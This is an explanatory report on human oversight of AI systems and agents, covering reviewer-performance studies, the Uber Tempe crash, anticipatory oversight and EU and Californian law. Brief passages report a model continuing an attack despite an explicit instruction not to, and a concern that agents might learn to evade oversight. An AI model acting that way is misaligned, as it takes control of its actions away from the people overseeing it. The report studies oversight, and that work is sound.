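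*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving AI agents and found that weaknesses in user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking for approval, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt had not made clear what users were agreeing to. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Such reports cannot show how often review fails, because people do not report the cases in which it works.

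*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 34 people decided on an agent's actions one at a time. Each person saw seven actions that went beyond what the agent should have been doing. Participants stopped about 60 percent of these while still allowing most of what the task required. That is substantial protection, but an experiment with seven such requests per person is weak evidence of how people behave after months of prompts.

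### People and AI together

A person who catches some of a system's errors may not improve its decisions overall. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper compared results across tasks using Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the individual scores.

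People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64, but did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). When the AI alone was better than the person, adding the person lowered performance by 0.54. When the person alone was better, the combination outperformed the person by 0.46.

In one of the experiments, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and people with the AI 69 percent. On a second task, identifying birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it override the AI when they shouldn't. If so, human review helps least on tasks where the AI most clearly outperforms the reviewer.

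The average loss was not consistent across years. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023. Most of the systems studied also predated generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have since updated their analysis in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which uses AI agents to find studies of generative AI, extract the numbers and repeat the analysis as new papers appear. By October 2026 it covered 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 without the outliers.

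The newer analysis is less encouraging about skilled reviewers. People gained a lot from AI when the AI was stronger than they were, but not when they were stronger. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which suggests giving reviewers a separate task rather than having them repeat the AI's work. These comparisons are exploratory, because studies that divide the work may also differ in other ways. The researchers' own checks of the AI agents were also small. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, so many of its models are older than those now in use.

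Neither analysis settles whether supervision prevents harm. In more than 95 percent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. This resembles a doctor approving a prescription renewal far more than someone watching a car drive itself. The scores also combine measures such as accuracy and speed, and a person who lowers average accuracy might still catch the few errors that would kill someone.

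### When review does more good than harm

Even a fairly careful reviewer can add more errors than they remove. Suppose that a system errs in a share *e* of its actions, that a reviewer catches a share *d* of the errors, and that the reviewer wrongly overrides a share *f* of the correct actions. Assume also that catching an error puts it right and that each wrong override creates a new error. Out of *N* actions, the number of errors after review is then

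*N* × [*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*]

If an AI system makes *N* decisions with an error rate of *e*, it will make *N* × *e* wrong decisions on average without human review. Suppose a reviewer corrects a fraction *d* of the wrong decisions but mistakenly overturns a fraction *f* of the correct ones. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, review helps only when *e* × *d* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*.

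If a system takes 10,000 actions and its error rate *e* is 1 percent, it makes 100 errors. A reviewer who detects 60 percent of them (*d*), about the share of overreaching actions that people stopped in the permissions experiment, catches 60 and misses 40. The net effect of the review then depends on what the reviewer does with the 9,900 correct actions.

| Share of correct actions wrongly overridden (*f*) | Errors missed | New errors | Total errors |
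|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.2% | 40 | about 20 | about 60 |
| 0.6% | 40 | about 59 | about 99 |
| 2% | 40 | 198 | 238 |

Because 99 of every 100 actions are correct, even a reviewer who overrides only 2 percent of the correct ones more than doubles the number of errors.

The result changes if one mistake is worse than the other. Review is then worthwhile when *e* × *d* × (harm from a missed error) exceeds (1 − *e*) × *f* × (harm from a wrong override). With *f* at 2 percent, the reviewer prevents 60 errors and creates 198, so a missed error must be at least 3.3 times as harmful as a wrong override. For the man with the blood-pressure tablets, it probably is, because a needless query may delay his renewal by a day, while a missed interaction may make him faint at the wheel. On the road the two harms can be closer, since a person who grabs the wheel from a car that is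 correctly avoiding a cyclist may cause a crash. At three minutes each, 10,000 reviews also take 500 hours, or more than eight hours for every error caught.

As a system improves, its reviewer must make fewer mistakes for review to help. If the error rate falls to 0.1 percent, 10,000 actions contain only ten errors, of which the reviewer catches six. Review then reduces the total number of errors only if the reviewer wrongly overrides fewer than about one correct action in 1,700. If people are worse at detecting rare failures, *d* will also fall. A review requirement that made sense when a company launched its system could therefore do harm two years later.

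One way around this is to send people only the doubtful cases. If a screening rule selects 500 of the 10,000 actions and these contain half of the errors, the same reviewer, with *f* still at 2 percent, catches 30 errors and creates nine. That leaves 79 errors instead of 238. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Microsoft has argued for a similar approach, in which only high-impact or uncertain actions go to a human reviewer. But nobody reviews the other 9,500 actions, so the scheme depends on how well the rule selects the actions likely to contain errors.

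Removing the reviewer therefore makes sense where errors are rare, a missed error is no worse than a wrong override, and no screening rule can find the doubtful cases. It makes much less sense where a missed error can kill and an override only causes delay. Removing the reviewer also does nothing about the 100 errors the system makes alone. If those are intolerable and no safeguard can catch them, it may be right not to build the system at all, which is the conclusion Bainbridge reached about industrial plants with very fast failures.

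### Policies that require oversight

Lawmakers have mostly assumed that oversight works. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policies from around the world, including laws, bills and guidance documents. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, 14 stress officials' discretion to depart from the algorithm, and seven require "meaningful" human input.

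Green argues that the evidence supports none of these approaches. An agency can get around a restriction on purely automated decisions by having someone rubber-stamp them. Discretion helps only if officials use it well, and often they don't. London police judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Many American judges, by contrast, overrode algorithms that recommended release, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. None of the policies precisely defines "meaningful" input.

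Second, Green argues that these policies do damage by offering false reassurance. An agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, then blame that official when the algorithm goes wrong. Green would still allow government agencies to use algorithms, but not to let them decide alone. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing, show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, and obtain public approval. Green argues that an agency should not use an untrustworthy algorithm even with a person in charge.

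Green's examples mostly concern tools such as risk scores. In one exception to the pattern of failed oversight, child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors. This case makes it hard to conclude that oversight never works, but it supports Green's demand that each agency test its own arrangement. Such testing is difficult for a new system because some weaknesses of supervision, such as fatigue, appear only after long use.

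### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, gave a name to the shifting of blame that Green describes. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the system. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilots the specified time to take over. The autopilot had met this standard, so only the pilots could count as having failed.

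Her most recent example was a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. A test car running Uber's driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds before the crash.

| Seconds before impact | What the car did | What the driver did |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Drove at about 45 mph | Looked down towards her phone |
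| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg, but never classified her as a pedestrian | Kept looking down |
| 3.9 | Came out of a curve, so that an attentive driver could have seen her | Kept looking down |
| 1.2 | Determined that a collision was imminent, but held back from braking | Was about to look up |
| 0.02 | Was still travelling at about 39 mph | Began to steer left |

Uber relied on the driver to handle much of the emergency. Its software did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It suppressed hard braking for a second to avoid reacting to false alarms and to give the driver time to take over, and after that it would not brake hard just to make a crash less severe. The company had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking because the car's radar and Uber's might interfere with each other. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car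 from two to one, and supervisors rarely looked at the footage from the cameras facing the drivers.

According to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, and prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. They declined to charge the company. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and that the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor said her only job was to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer replied that Uber had made an eventual crash inevitable by leaving her alone in the car.

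Vasquez had some control over the crash for which she was blamed. Elish wrote before the NTSB's final report, which concluded that Vasquez had been streaming video on her phone throughout the trip. Her lawyers said that the show was playing but that she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. But it also described long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the drop in attention that occurs when people oversee a system that seldom fails, and it listed Uber's poor oversight of its drivers as a contributing factor. Uber had relied on a kind of attention that people are known to be bad at sustaining, and only Vasquez received a criminal sentence.

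To help operators supervise its cars after the crash, Uber put a second operator back in each one, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift and installed cameras that alert drivers who look away for several seconds. It also left the Volvo's emergency braking on, so it depended less on the operators.

### Better support for supervisors

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue for helping supervisors. They accept most of the evidence against human supervision and extend Bainbridge's irony to AI agents, arguing that using an agent for long periods weakens the judgement and skill a person needs to oversee it. They also describe a feedback loop in which developers may treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well and train the next version on it. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will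 favour agents that produce smooth, confident summaries, which are even harder to check.

One proposed remedy is to design the software and the job around the limits of human attention. Reviewers might have to record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, so that it can't anchor their judgement. Automatic checks could handle whatever needs no judgement, and the agent could then present a whole unit of work for review instead of asking about each step. Employers could rotate reviewers, enforce breaks, have reviewers regularly do the task without AI, and bar anyone who profits from an approval from giving it.

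They also suggest planting known errors in the agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. This would measure *d* directly, and planting difficult but correct cases would measure *f*. An organisation could then tell whether its reviewers are helping. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a machine's failure rate to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting it. Planting only a few errors and disclosing them afterwards might avoid this. However, such tests are also a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi acknowledge.

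Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that people may not adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, because a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person must authorise, often as part of a long plan. They also doubt that well-trained AI will make oversight unnecessary, because the training often relies on human approval and so inherits its weaknesses.

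Their diagnosis has better support than their remedies, many of which nobody has yet tested on people overseeing modern agents. The evidence for training supervisors to have realistic expectations, for example, is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence that early experiences with a system strongly shape how people use it later, but in *Bias in the Loop* the quality of the AI's first three suggestions made little difference to how people handled the next seven. The organisational measures are also unavailable to individual users. Uber could bring back a second operator, but someone using an agent at home has no colleague to take over when they get tired.

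### Oversight before the agent acts

People can instead do more of the supervising in advance. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine a research leader whose AI agent handles dozens of items of her correspondence an hour. If she approves every reply, she might as well write them herself. If she only reviews overall patterns occasionally, she may learn too late that the agent has told a journalist about unpublished results. Messages that each look unimportant can together do serious damage.

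Under anticipatory oversight, she would work in three stages. First she writes a "normative agenda" of rules, constraints, values and the conditions under which the agent must consult her. She might let it schedule meetings freely, forbid it to mention unpublished work and require it to ask before answering any journalist. The agent then acts on its own within the agenda. Afterwards she inspects its logs and its reasons for acting, and revises the agenda for the next round. The agenda also covers her broader aims, which ordinary operating limits can miss. A car, for example, can respond perfectly to every reason to brake or change lanes without accounting for its owner's preference to arrive safely rather than quickly.

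Baum and colleagues present this as a supplement to supervision during operation. Someone must still notice, understand, decide and act whenever the agent hands a decision back, but this happens in fewer cases and on terms set beforehand. They also hold that whoever writes the agenda must answer for what the agent does, even without being at fault, because that person had the chance to take precautions.

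That could create another moral crumple zone, in which a customer is held responsible for defects in a product she bought. To prevent this, Baum and colleagues distinguish four ways the arrangement can fail: the agenda may leave something out, the system may translate the agenda badly, the agent may not comply, or the person may miss the problem on inspection. The customer can do little about a bad translation or an agent that doesn't comply. When UK AISI replayed the Mythos 5 incident, for example, the model sometimes continued its attack despite an explicit instruction not to.

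Early evidence suggests that writing good rules is also hard. The permissions experiment asked some participants to set their own rules for the agent in advance. Among the first 94 people analyzed, who were randomly assigned to conditions, these rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than asking about each action did (95 percent confidence interval 10 to 40 points). When the rules sent an overreaching action back for a decision, people approved it 67 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent among those who decided on every action. Because the rules determined which actions came back, these figures do not show that writing rules made people less careful. A full test of anticipatory oversight would follow people through many rounds of inspection and revision, because Baum and colleagues expect the rules to improve over those rounds.

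## What general law requires

European lawmakers have made human oversight a legal duty for many risky AI systems, despite the mixed evidence on how well supervisors perform. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires that a person be able to step in, but it does not forbid full autonomy. The requirement does not apply directly to driverless cars or most chatbots. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, comes closer to banning full autonomy, but it covers only certain decisions about individuals and has broad exceptions.

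### Which systems the AI Act covers

Most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes two ways a system can be high-risk. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as those on lifts and medical devices. The product must also require an outside assessment. Alternatively, the system's intended use may fall within one of the eight areas in Annex III, which include employment, education and the courts.

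Both routes have exceptions. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) excludes components used solely for convenience or efficiency, unless their failure would endanger someone. Software that shortens the wait for a lift would normally be excluded, but not software that stops the doors from closing on people. In the Annex III areas, a provider whose system does not profile people can argue that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the European Commission has drafted guidelines on classification. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) explains that under the draft, adding a person does not take a system out of the high-risk class if that person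 cannot in practice overturn its output.

Gardhouse and colleagues point out that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. An agent that books holidays usually isn't high-risk, so the Act's oversight rules do not apply to it, no matter how autonomously it acts.

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products.

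| System | Does Article 14, on human oversight, apply directly? | From when |
|---|---|---|
| Software that screens job applicants | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in a medical device | Yes, alongside medical device law | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk AI in machinery | No, but machinery law must include similar requirements | 2 August 2028 |
| Self-driving system in a car | No, but regulators must take its requirements into account in new vehicle rules | No fixed date |
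| General-purpose chatbot | Usually not | – |

The products differ because Annex I has two parts. For products in Section A, including medical devices, the Act applies together with the product's own safety law. For those in Section B, including cars and aircraft, almost none of the Act applies directly, and the EU is supposed to write matching requirements into the law for each type of product. The amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE estimated in *AI omnibus* (2026) that this would save a typical small manufacturer up to €600,000 in the first year, and complained that makers of medical devices still face overlapping rules. Those makers may get some relief, because by August 2027 the Commission must specify which of the Act's duties it can limit where a product's own law protects people at least as well. The oversight duty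 could be one of them.

Many systems will remain exempt after the duties take effect. A system already on the market when its date arrives is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the exemption covers new units of the same model. A hiring tool launched in 2026 could therefore be used for years without meeting Article 14, though it would lose the exemption sooner if its provider made major changes to the software. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

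### A power to intervene

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an official online copy of the provision, lists what an overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
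- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state

An overseer can have all of these abilities without approving a single action. Article 14 requires approval only for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for police and border authorities. Lawmakers knew how to require approval before action, but for other high-risk systems they chose to require what Baum and Laux call a switch rather than a gate.

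The Act is less clear about how closely the person overseeing a system must watch it. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, so a more autonomous system may need more of it. But providers can build some of the protection into the system. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, a law firm's copy of part of the Act's preamble, mentions operational constraints that the system cannot override. The power to "reverse" an output also suggests that some corrections can come after it has taken effect. That is enough when a school place has been wrongly refused, but it does little for a patient who has already taken the wrong drug.

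Article 14 binds the provider, while the European Commission's *Article 26* sets duties for the deployer, the organisation using the system. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think that the system poses a risk even when used as instructed, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities. These duties secure ultimate human control and make later review possible. They do not limit the number of cases per overseer, so an employer could put one trained person in charge of an agent that handles thousands. A regulator could argue that someone with that workload lacks the necessary support.

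Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, argues that regulators cannot readily check whether an overseer is able to intervene. They can see that a company appointed and trained someone, but that is weak evidence that the person would notice a mistake. Bauer cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5 percent of the errors they made with AI assistance. Inspectors could get better evidence by asking for the results of tests with planted errors, like those Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi propose, but Article 14 does not expressly require such tests.

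### Whether AI agents can comply

Lawyers and researchers disagreed in 2026 about whether an AI agent that plans and carries out long sequences of actions can meet Article 14. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) take the strictest position in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, concluding that high-risk agents with untraceable behavioural drift cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. An agent drifts when its behaviour changes during use, for example as it accumulates memories or adjusts to feedback. A provider has a system assessed as it stands at a certain time, and a big enough unforeseen change legally makes it a modified system that needs a new assessment. If nobody can trace the changes, the provider cannot tell when a new assessment is needed, and an overseer cannot know the system's current limits. Nannini and colleagues also worry that agents trained by trial and error might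 learn to evade oversight.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue more broadly that the Act suits systems with clear boundaries, stable risks and distinct roles for developers and users, and that its approach to oversight fits poorly with systems meant to work largely without people. Their opening example is an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine. It sold metal cubes below cost, gave large discounts to employees who asked and at one point offered to deliver products in person. An improved version did better at Anthropic but lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices, where it gave away a games console. These losses came from many outputs, so an overseer who could override any single sale might still have missed the pattern.

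Baum and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that anticipatory oversight, in which people set an agent's limits in advance and revise them later, reduces risk during operation and so arguably complies with Article 14.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. Nannini and colleagues rule out only high-risk agents whose drift is untraceable, and those agents would also fail Baum and colleagues' requirement that people can inspect an agent's behaviour. The disagreement is about what a person must be able to override. If Article 14 requires a chance to stop each harmful action before it takes effect, an agent that sends a hundred emails an hour will probably fail. A well-logged agent can pass if it is enough that people can keep the whole operation within limits, halt it and reverse its mistakes. The words "in any particular situation" favour the first reading. The words "as appropriate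 and proportionate" and the acceptance of built-in measures favour the second, which also fits better with the Act's definition of AI systems as having "varying levels of autonomy". But the second reading is much less convincing for actions that nobody can undo.

According to Nannini and colleagues, the Commission's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents by early 2026, and the European standards bodies were still drafting the technical standards on oversight. The high-risk duties do not start until December 2027, so no regulator can yet test either reading by enforcing Article 14.

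### Exploiting vulnerable people

Article 5 of the Act bans some practices whatever the level of human control. One ban covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts the person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or someone else. The provider need not have intended the distortion. According to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and each case requires its own assessment.

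Suppose an agent selling loans learns that people who have just missed a rent payment will accept almost any interest rate, and starts to target them. If this pushes them into ruinous debt, the practice may well fall under the ban in Article 5, and having an employee approve every offer would not make it lawful. An agent that sells suitable loans to the same people does not breach Article 5 merely because nobody watches it.

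The list of vulnerabilities is too narrow for systems that talk with people in crisis. It covers children by age and may cover long-term mental illness as a disability, but a healthy adult whose judgement fails briefly during a crisis does not easily fit any of the three grounds. A neighbouring ban on manipulative or deceptive techniques might help that person, but only if the system uses such techniques, and a chatbot can do harm simply by agreeing with whatever a distressed user writes.

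### Decisions by software alone

The GDPR's Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Baum and Laux observe that lawyers widely read this as requiring a person to take part in the decision itself. On this reading, a person must be involved before the decision takes effect, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act requires that a person be able to intervene or stop the system. Under guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, the person involved in the decision must have the authority and competence to change it, so routinely clicking "approve" is not enough.

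An organisation may still leave such a decision to software if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the result. Software may use sensitive data, such as health records, in these decisions only with explicit consent or under a law serving a substantial public interest. Article 22 fits decisions about a known individual, such as refusing a loan, but is a poor fit for a car's decision whether to brake for a stranger.

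In the *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made Article 22 harder to avoid. A German bank had refused a woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a low score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, a company could split a decision into an automated score and a human sign-off, neither of which Article 22 would cover. The court also treated the article as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

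In November 2025 the Commission proposed loosening Article 22 of the GDPR. The rewritten article would specify that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. This would remove one of the strongest arguments against relying on the contract exception. The AI Act amendment of July 2026 is separate and left the GDPR unchanged.

The UK has already gone further with its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaces the general restriction with permission to take significant decisions by software alone on most legal grounds, unless the decisions rely on sensitive data. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, contest it and obtain human intervention. These safeguards apply unless a person had "meaningful" involvement in the decision. In practice, the UK has replaced human involvement in the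 decision with human intervention on request, which helps only those who realise that something went wrong and have the energy to complain.

### Who pays when nobody was supervising

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for harm caused by defects, even if no one was at fault. Member states must adopt it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

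If a man faints because the renewal software overlooked a dangerous combination of drugs, the manufacturer's liability depends little on whether a doctor approved the renewal. If the software was defective, the manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes him because the doctor also made a mistake, although it may later try to recover part of the money from the doctor. This helps protect against moral crumple zones. If the man hits a cyclist, the cyclist can claim as well, because the directive protects anyone who suffers the harm, not only the user.

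A defect is hard to prove in software that few people understand. Bauer notes that the directive lets courts order the disclosure of evidence and presume a defect, or its link to the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Courts can also presume a defect if the product breaches mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. A manufacturer that ignored Article 14 might therefore face this presumption once that article applies.

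Some victims will still receive nothing from the manufacturer. The manufacturer can escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, unless national law removes this defence. The defence roughly matches what remains of Matthias's responsibility gap, which is harm that nobody could have anticipated. The directive also covers only certain losses, such as injury (including medically recognised psychological harm) and damage to private property. It does not compensate someone for a job or loan they failed to get.

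A claim against the organisation that used the system, for example for poor supervision, usually depends on national law and often requires proof of fault. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier to prove, but according to Bauer it dropped the proposal in February 2025 and has not replaced it.

### Reaching a person and recognising a machine

Several laws entitle customers to speak to a human in particular settings, but no general EU rule gives every customer that right. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms and other intermediaries to offer users a means of contact that does not rely solely on automated tools. Large and medium-sized platforms must also have qualified staff supervise decisions on users' complaints. Since June 2026, consumers buying financial services online have been able to ask for a person before signing a contract if the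 seller uses a chatbot or similar tool. A broader Spanish law, adopted in December 2025, bars larger companies and providers of basic services from fully automating customer service.

These rights let a company use a fully autonomous system as long as it keeps some staff. They suit complaints and contracts, where a day's delay is usually tolerable. They are less useful to someone who needs help immediately or does not think to ask for it.

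Article 50 of the AI Act has also required, since 2 August 2026, that systems interacting directly with people inform them that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably attentive person. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a commentary on the Act, links the duty to the risk of impersonation or deceit. The July amendment did not delay this duty, but it gave existing systems until 2 December 2026 to comply with a separate duty to mark artificially generated content.

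American states have narrower rules. Since 2019, California has banned bots that mislead people about being artificial in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Utah requires companies to disclose their use of generative AI when a customer clearly asks, and licensed professionals must disclose it without being asked in high-risk interactions, such as those involving medical advice.

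Disclosing that a system is an AI does not limit what it can do, and the disclosure's value depends on what people can do with the information. Someone who learns that a chatbot is handling their insurance claim can speak to a person only if the insurer employs one to answer.

### Principles beyond the EU

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, adopted by 193 states in 2021, contains the strongest general statement against full autonomy: "As a rule, life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems." It also calls for humans to make the final determination when a decision may be irreversible. Read literally, this would rule out driverless cars, which must decide in a fraction of a second whether to brake or swerve. But the recommendation accepts that people may choose to cede control in limited contexts because a machine is more effective, provided that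 humans remain ultimately responsible. The principle makes more sense for deliberate choices about a known person, such as withdrawing life support, than for emergency braking. The recommendation is not legally binding, so governments can choose the interpretation that suits them.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. States that ratify it must ensure "adequate" oversight suited to the context and risk, and must seek to ensure that people are told, where appropriate, when they are interacting with AI. These duties apply most firmly to public authorities, and states have more choice in how they address risks from private companies. The treaty does not require a person to approve each decision.

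South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is binding. Operators of "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care, transport, hiring and lending must provide for human management and supervision and tell users in advance that AI is involved. Like the EU's approach, the Act makes people responsible for supervising the system without requiring them to approve everything it does.

### An agent that rejects job applicants

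In a hypothetical case, a retailer in the EU advertises twenty jobs and receives 2,000 applications. An AI agent that the retailer bought from a software company scores them all, emails rejections to the 1,600 lowest-scoring applicants without human review, and passes a ranked list of the other 400 to a recruiter.

The AI Act permits this arrangement and doesn't require the retailer to have anyone read the 1,600 applications. Annex III includes software that filters job applications, so the agent is high-risk. From December 2027 it must meet Article 14, unless the exemption for older systems applies. The recruiter must then be able to understand how the agent scores people, restore a rejected applicant and stop the agent. Delaying the emails by a day would let the recruiter correct mistakes before they reached anyone. Under Article 26 the retailer must also train the recruiter, keep the logs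 and tell applicants that it is using the system.

The GDPR is a much bigger obstacle and already applies. Its preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of the decisions Article 22 is meant to cover. The retailer could hardly rely on consent, since people who need a job are not free to refuse. It might argue that automation is necessary for entering into a contract. The data protection authorities accept that this may be true for an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications and cannot otherwise draw up a shortlist. But one person could read the retailer's 2,000 applications in 100 hours, at three minutes each, so the argument looks weak. It would be stronger under the Commission's proposed change. In the UK, the retailer could probably reject the 1,600 applicants automatically if it told them the decision was automated and offered a human review,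 and if the agent did not rely on sensitive data such as health records.

The other 400 applicants may be no better protected. If the recruiter invites the top forty on the list, the score has determined the outcome, and under *SCHUFA* the company that produced the score may itself have made an automated decision. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes a more cautious design, developed with a bank. Software reads, scores, ranks and shortlists the applications, and human resources staff make the final decision. Even then, the staff may never see an applicant who misses the shortlist. To give that person a real human decision, the recruiter would have to examine the proposed rejections as well as the proposed interviews.

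An applicant who suspects unfair treatment cannot use the Product Liability Directive, because it does not cover the loss of a job opportunity. She can seek compensation for a breach of the GDPR or rely on discrimination law, but either way she needs to know why the agent rejected her. Article 86 of the AI Act provides a right to an explanation from the deployer of a high-risk system. However, Punzi and colleagues found that a company building a recruitment tool on another firm's general-purpose model may be unable to get the technical information it needs about that model. The retailer would then still owe her an explanation, but its supplier could not give it all the information required.

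## Driverless cars: permits, operating limits and remote help

Most driving decisions come too fast for a person to approve, and a cyclist cannot ask someone to review a car's decision to turn, as a rejected job applicant can with a hiring decision. The law on driverless cars therefore places human control mostly before the trip, through permits and operating limits, and after it, through reports and restrictions. During the trip, a worker may help remotely, but usually only when the car requests it.

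California's rules set out each of these stages in detail. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved a new version in April 2026.

### From testing to paid rides

A company first defines its operating limits, such as the areas, types of road, speeds and hours in which its cars will drive themselves. Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, it must certify that the cars cannot drive themselves outside these limits. It must also list common conditions that the cars cannot handle reliably, such as fog, snow or construction zones, and describe how the cars will react to them. The company must tell local authorities which roads it will use and when, but these rules do not require their consent.

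The company then tests the cars. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires it to try them under controlled conditions before using public roads, and to show that it could pay $5 million in damages. Under the first permit, a trained driver sits behind the wheel, ready to take over immediately. A second permit allows testing with nobody in the driver's seat. Members of the public may ride in test cars, but the company may not charge them. According to Fredly's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a company must complete 50,000 miles in each phase for ordinary cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks. Four average American drivers cover about 50,000 miles in a year, so this much testing can reveal common faults but provides little evidence about rare ones.

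To make up for this, the company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk. For driverless cars, the safety case must explain what triggers a request for remote help, what the remote worker can see, how long the signal takes and how the company trains its staff.

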